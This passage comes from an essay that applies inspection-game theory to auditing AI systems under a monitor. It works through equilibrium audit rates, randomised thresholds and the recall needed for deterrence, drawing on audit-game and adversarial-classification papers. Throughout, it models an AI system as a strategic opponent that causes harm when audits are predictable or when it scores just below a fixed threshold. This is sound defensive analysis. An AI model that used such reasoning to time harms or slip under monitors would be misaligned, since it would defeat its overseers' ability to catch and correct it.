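The only stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, is for the company and the system each to choose at random with certain probabilities. If the company always audited, the system would behave and the audits would waste money. If the company then stopped auditing, the system would cause harm and auditing would become worthwhile again.

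Let p be the chance of an audit. The system is indifferent between behaving and causing harm when

−4p + (1 − p) = 0

so p is 20%. Let q be the chance that the system causes harm. The company is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when

$50 = q × $100,000

so q is 1 in 2,000. This is also the cut-off probability from the expected-cost rule. If harm were more common than that, the company would audit every task, and if it were rarer, the company would audit none. In the game, the base rate is a consequence of the company's costs, so a company that changed its auditing policy could not count on the old rate.

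These probabilities imply that a heavier penalty for being caught reduces audits but not harm, a result known as the paradox of penalties. If the system lost 9 units when caught instead of 4, the audit rate would fall from 20% to 10%, but the rate of harm would stay at 1 in 2,000. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model of AI oversight with a solver and an auditor, where the solver's rate of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's payoffs.

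The company can do better by committing to an audit rate in advance. If it credibly announces a rate slightly above 20%, the system's best choice is always to behave. The audits must also be unpredictable. If the company audited every fifth task on a fixed schedule, it would do about as many audits, but the system could cause harm in the other four tasks without risk of being caught.

Public transport shows how this can fail in practice. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses ticket checks in Munich, where the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. In equilibrium, the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine, and fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. Munich's rate of checks was close to the equilibrium rate. Avenhaus suggests that the fines fell short partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the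 inspectors and avoided them, so the checks weren't random.

Auditing a random 20% would take 20,000 audits a day, far more than the 200 the company can do. If it chose its 200 audits at random, it would catch only 0.2% of harms, which would deter a system only if being caught lost it at least 499 times what success gained it. Auditing the 200 highest scores would catch 54% of harms, so a loss of 0.85 times the gain would be enough.

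However, a fixed threshold is predictable too. Dritsoula and colleagues let the attacker choose its behaviour with the classifier in mind, and find that the defender has to randomise between several thresholds. The company could apply this by moving some audits to trajectories scoring just below 2.89. Spreading those audits over all unflagged traffic would deter very little, because 20 random audits a day would have only a 0.02% chance of catching a given harm there.

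### A cap that comes from incentives

Avenhaus also considers an inspector whose test can raise false alarms, and derives a false positive rate from what it takes to deter a violation. The inspector announces the rate α in advance. Let β be the resulting miss rate, d the violator's gain from an undetected violation, b the penalty for a detected one, and f the cost of a false alarm to someone who obeyed the rules. Obeying is better when

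−fα > −b(1 − β) + dβ

If false alarms cost the inspected party very little, this means that recall must be greater than

d ÷ (b + d)

Suppose an AI system, or a person misusing one, loses as much when caught as it gains from success. The company then needs a recall above 50%. A threshold just below 3 would achieve this and produce about 135 false flags a day, which the company's reviewers can handle. If the gain were three times the penalty, the company would need a recall above 75%, which would mean a false positive rate of about 1% and five times as many reviewers as it has. The conventional 1% cap would then be right, but because of the ratio of gain to penalty rather than convention.

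When deterrence works, there is no harm to catch, and all 135 daily flags are false. The monitor would then look useless to anyone who judged it by its precision or by the number of harms its reviewers found.

The calculation requires an opponent that responds to penalties. That is a fair assumption for a user who would lose an account, but nobody knows whether a deployed AI model would weigh the risk of shutdown or retraining in this way. If it wouldn't, audits can still stop harm, but they won't deter it.

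### Spreading audits over time and targets

Von Stengel works out how an inspector should spread a few inspections over many periods. With one inspection for ten periods, and a penalty equal to the gain from one successful violation, the inspector should choose each of the first nine periods with probability 1/11 and the last with probability 2/11. This lowers a violator's expected gain only from 1 to 0.82. Five inspections would lower it to 0.20.

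The inspector's best plan depends only on how many periods and inspections remain, not on how many violations have already succeeded. This is useful for an AI company, which usually doesn't find out about the harms it misses.

Other models spread audits over targets of different value. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) uses the example of a hospital that checks whether employees are snooping in patients' records. The hospital announces the probability of auditing each record, and the employee then chooses the most attractive record.

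Suppose one record is worth 4 to the employee and another is worth 1, and an employee caught in an audit gains nothing and pays a fine of 1. If the hospital can audit only one record, it minimizes the employee's best expected gain by auditing the first with probability 5/7 and the second with probability 2/7. The employee then expects to gain 3/7 from either record. Raising the fine to 2 and auditing with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 would reduce this gain to zero. But Blocki and colleagues also count punishment as a loss for the hospital, since heavy fines can create a fearful workplace and reduce productivity.

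*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors, some of whom lack the expertise or authority to examine certain targets. An AI company has the same problem if only two of its 16 reviewers can judge a suspicious biology task. Those two could run out of time while the others are still free to do more audits.

The opponent in these games chooses whether or where to break the rules. In adversarial classification, the opponent can also change what the classifier sees. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game in which a spammer can alter their own emails but not anyone else's. The spammer makes a change only if it costs less than getting past the filter is worth, and won't change an email so much that it no longer sells the product. In the paper's experiments, a filter that anticipated these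 changes did much better than a standard one.

Bayesian methods can account for a strategic opponent. Dalvi and colleagues include a base rate of spam in their model, and Dritsoula and colleagues include a probability that the defender is facing an attacker. Computation is the harder problem, because Dalvi and colleagues explain that the number of possible strategies grows so fast with the number of features that finding an equilibrium is generally impractical. They mostly study one move by each side instead. They also consider it highly unrealistic to expect spammers to play perfectly, as they would in an equilibrium.

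### The disagreements that remain

Much of the apparent conflict over method between AI control research and detection theory disappears when both assume a strategic opponent. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data. Dritsoula and colleagues describe this approach as one where the inspector chooses a test with a given false alarm probability and the inspected party chooses how to violate the rules. This is very close to the AI control convention of fixing a false positive rate and maximising the harm caught, and it predates AI control research by two decades.

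The base rate and the value of a catch are mainly questions of fact. Evidence about whether a model's harmful actions are connected, or about what a company would do after a catch, could settle them. A catch might not end a model's use altogether. For example, after the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI improved the model's training and then restored limited access.

Aiming for a good average and aiming for a good worst case are different methods. Two people who choose different ones could divide the 200 audits differently even if they agree about everything in the example of coding and research tasks, including that nobody can say how likely a model is to exploit the monitor's weakness.

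With one monitor and one queue, though, most of these disputes don't affect today's threshold. Apart from any audits it randomises, the company should audit the 200 highest scores whether it plans for the average case or the worst case, and whether a catch is worth $100,000 or $185,000. The disputes do affect how many reviewers it should hire. It needs fewer than it has now if it only has to deter a system that loses as much as it gains, but more than 5,000 under the unrestricted minimax rule.
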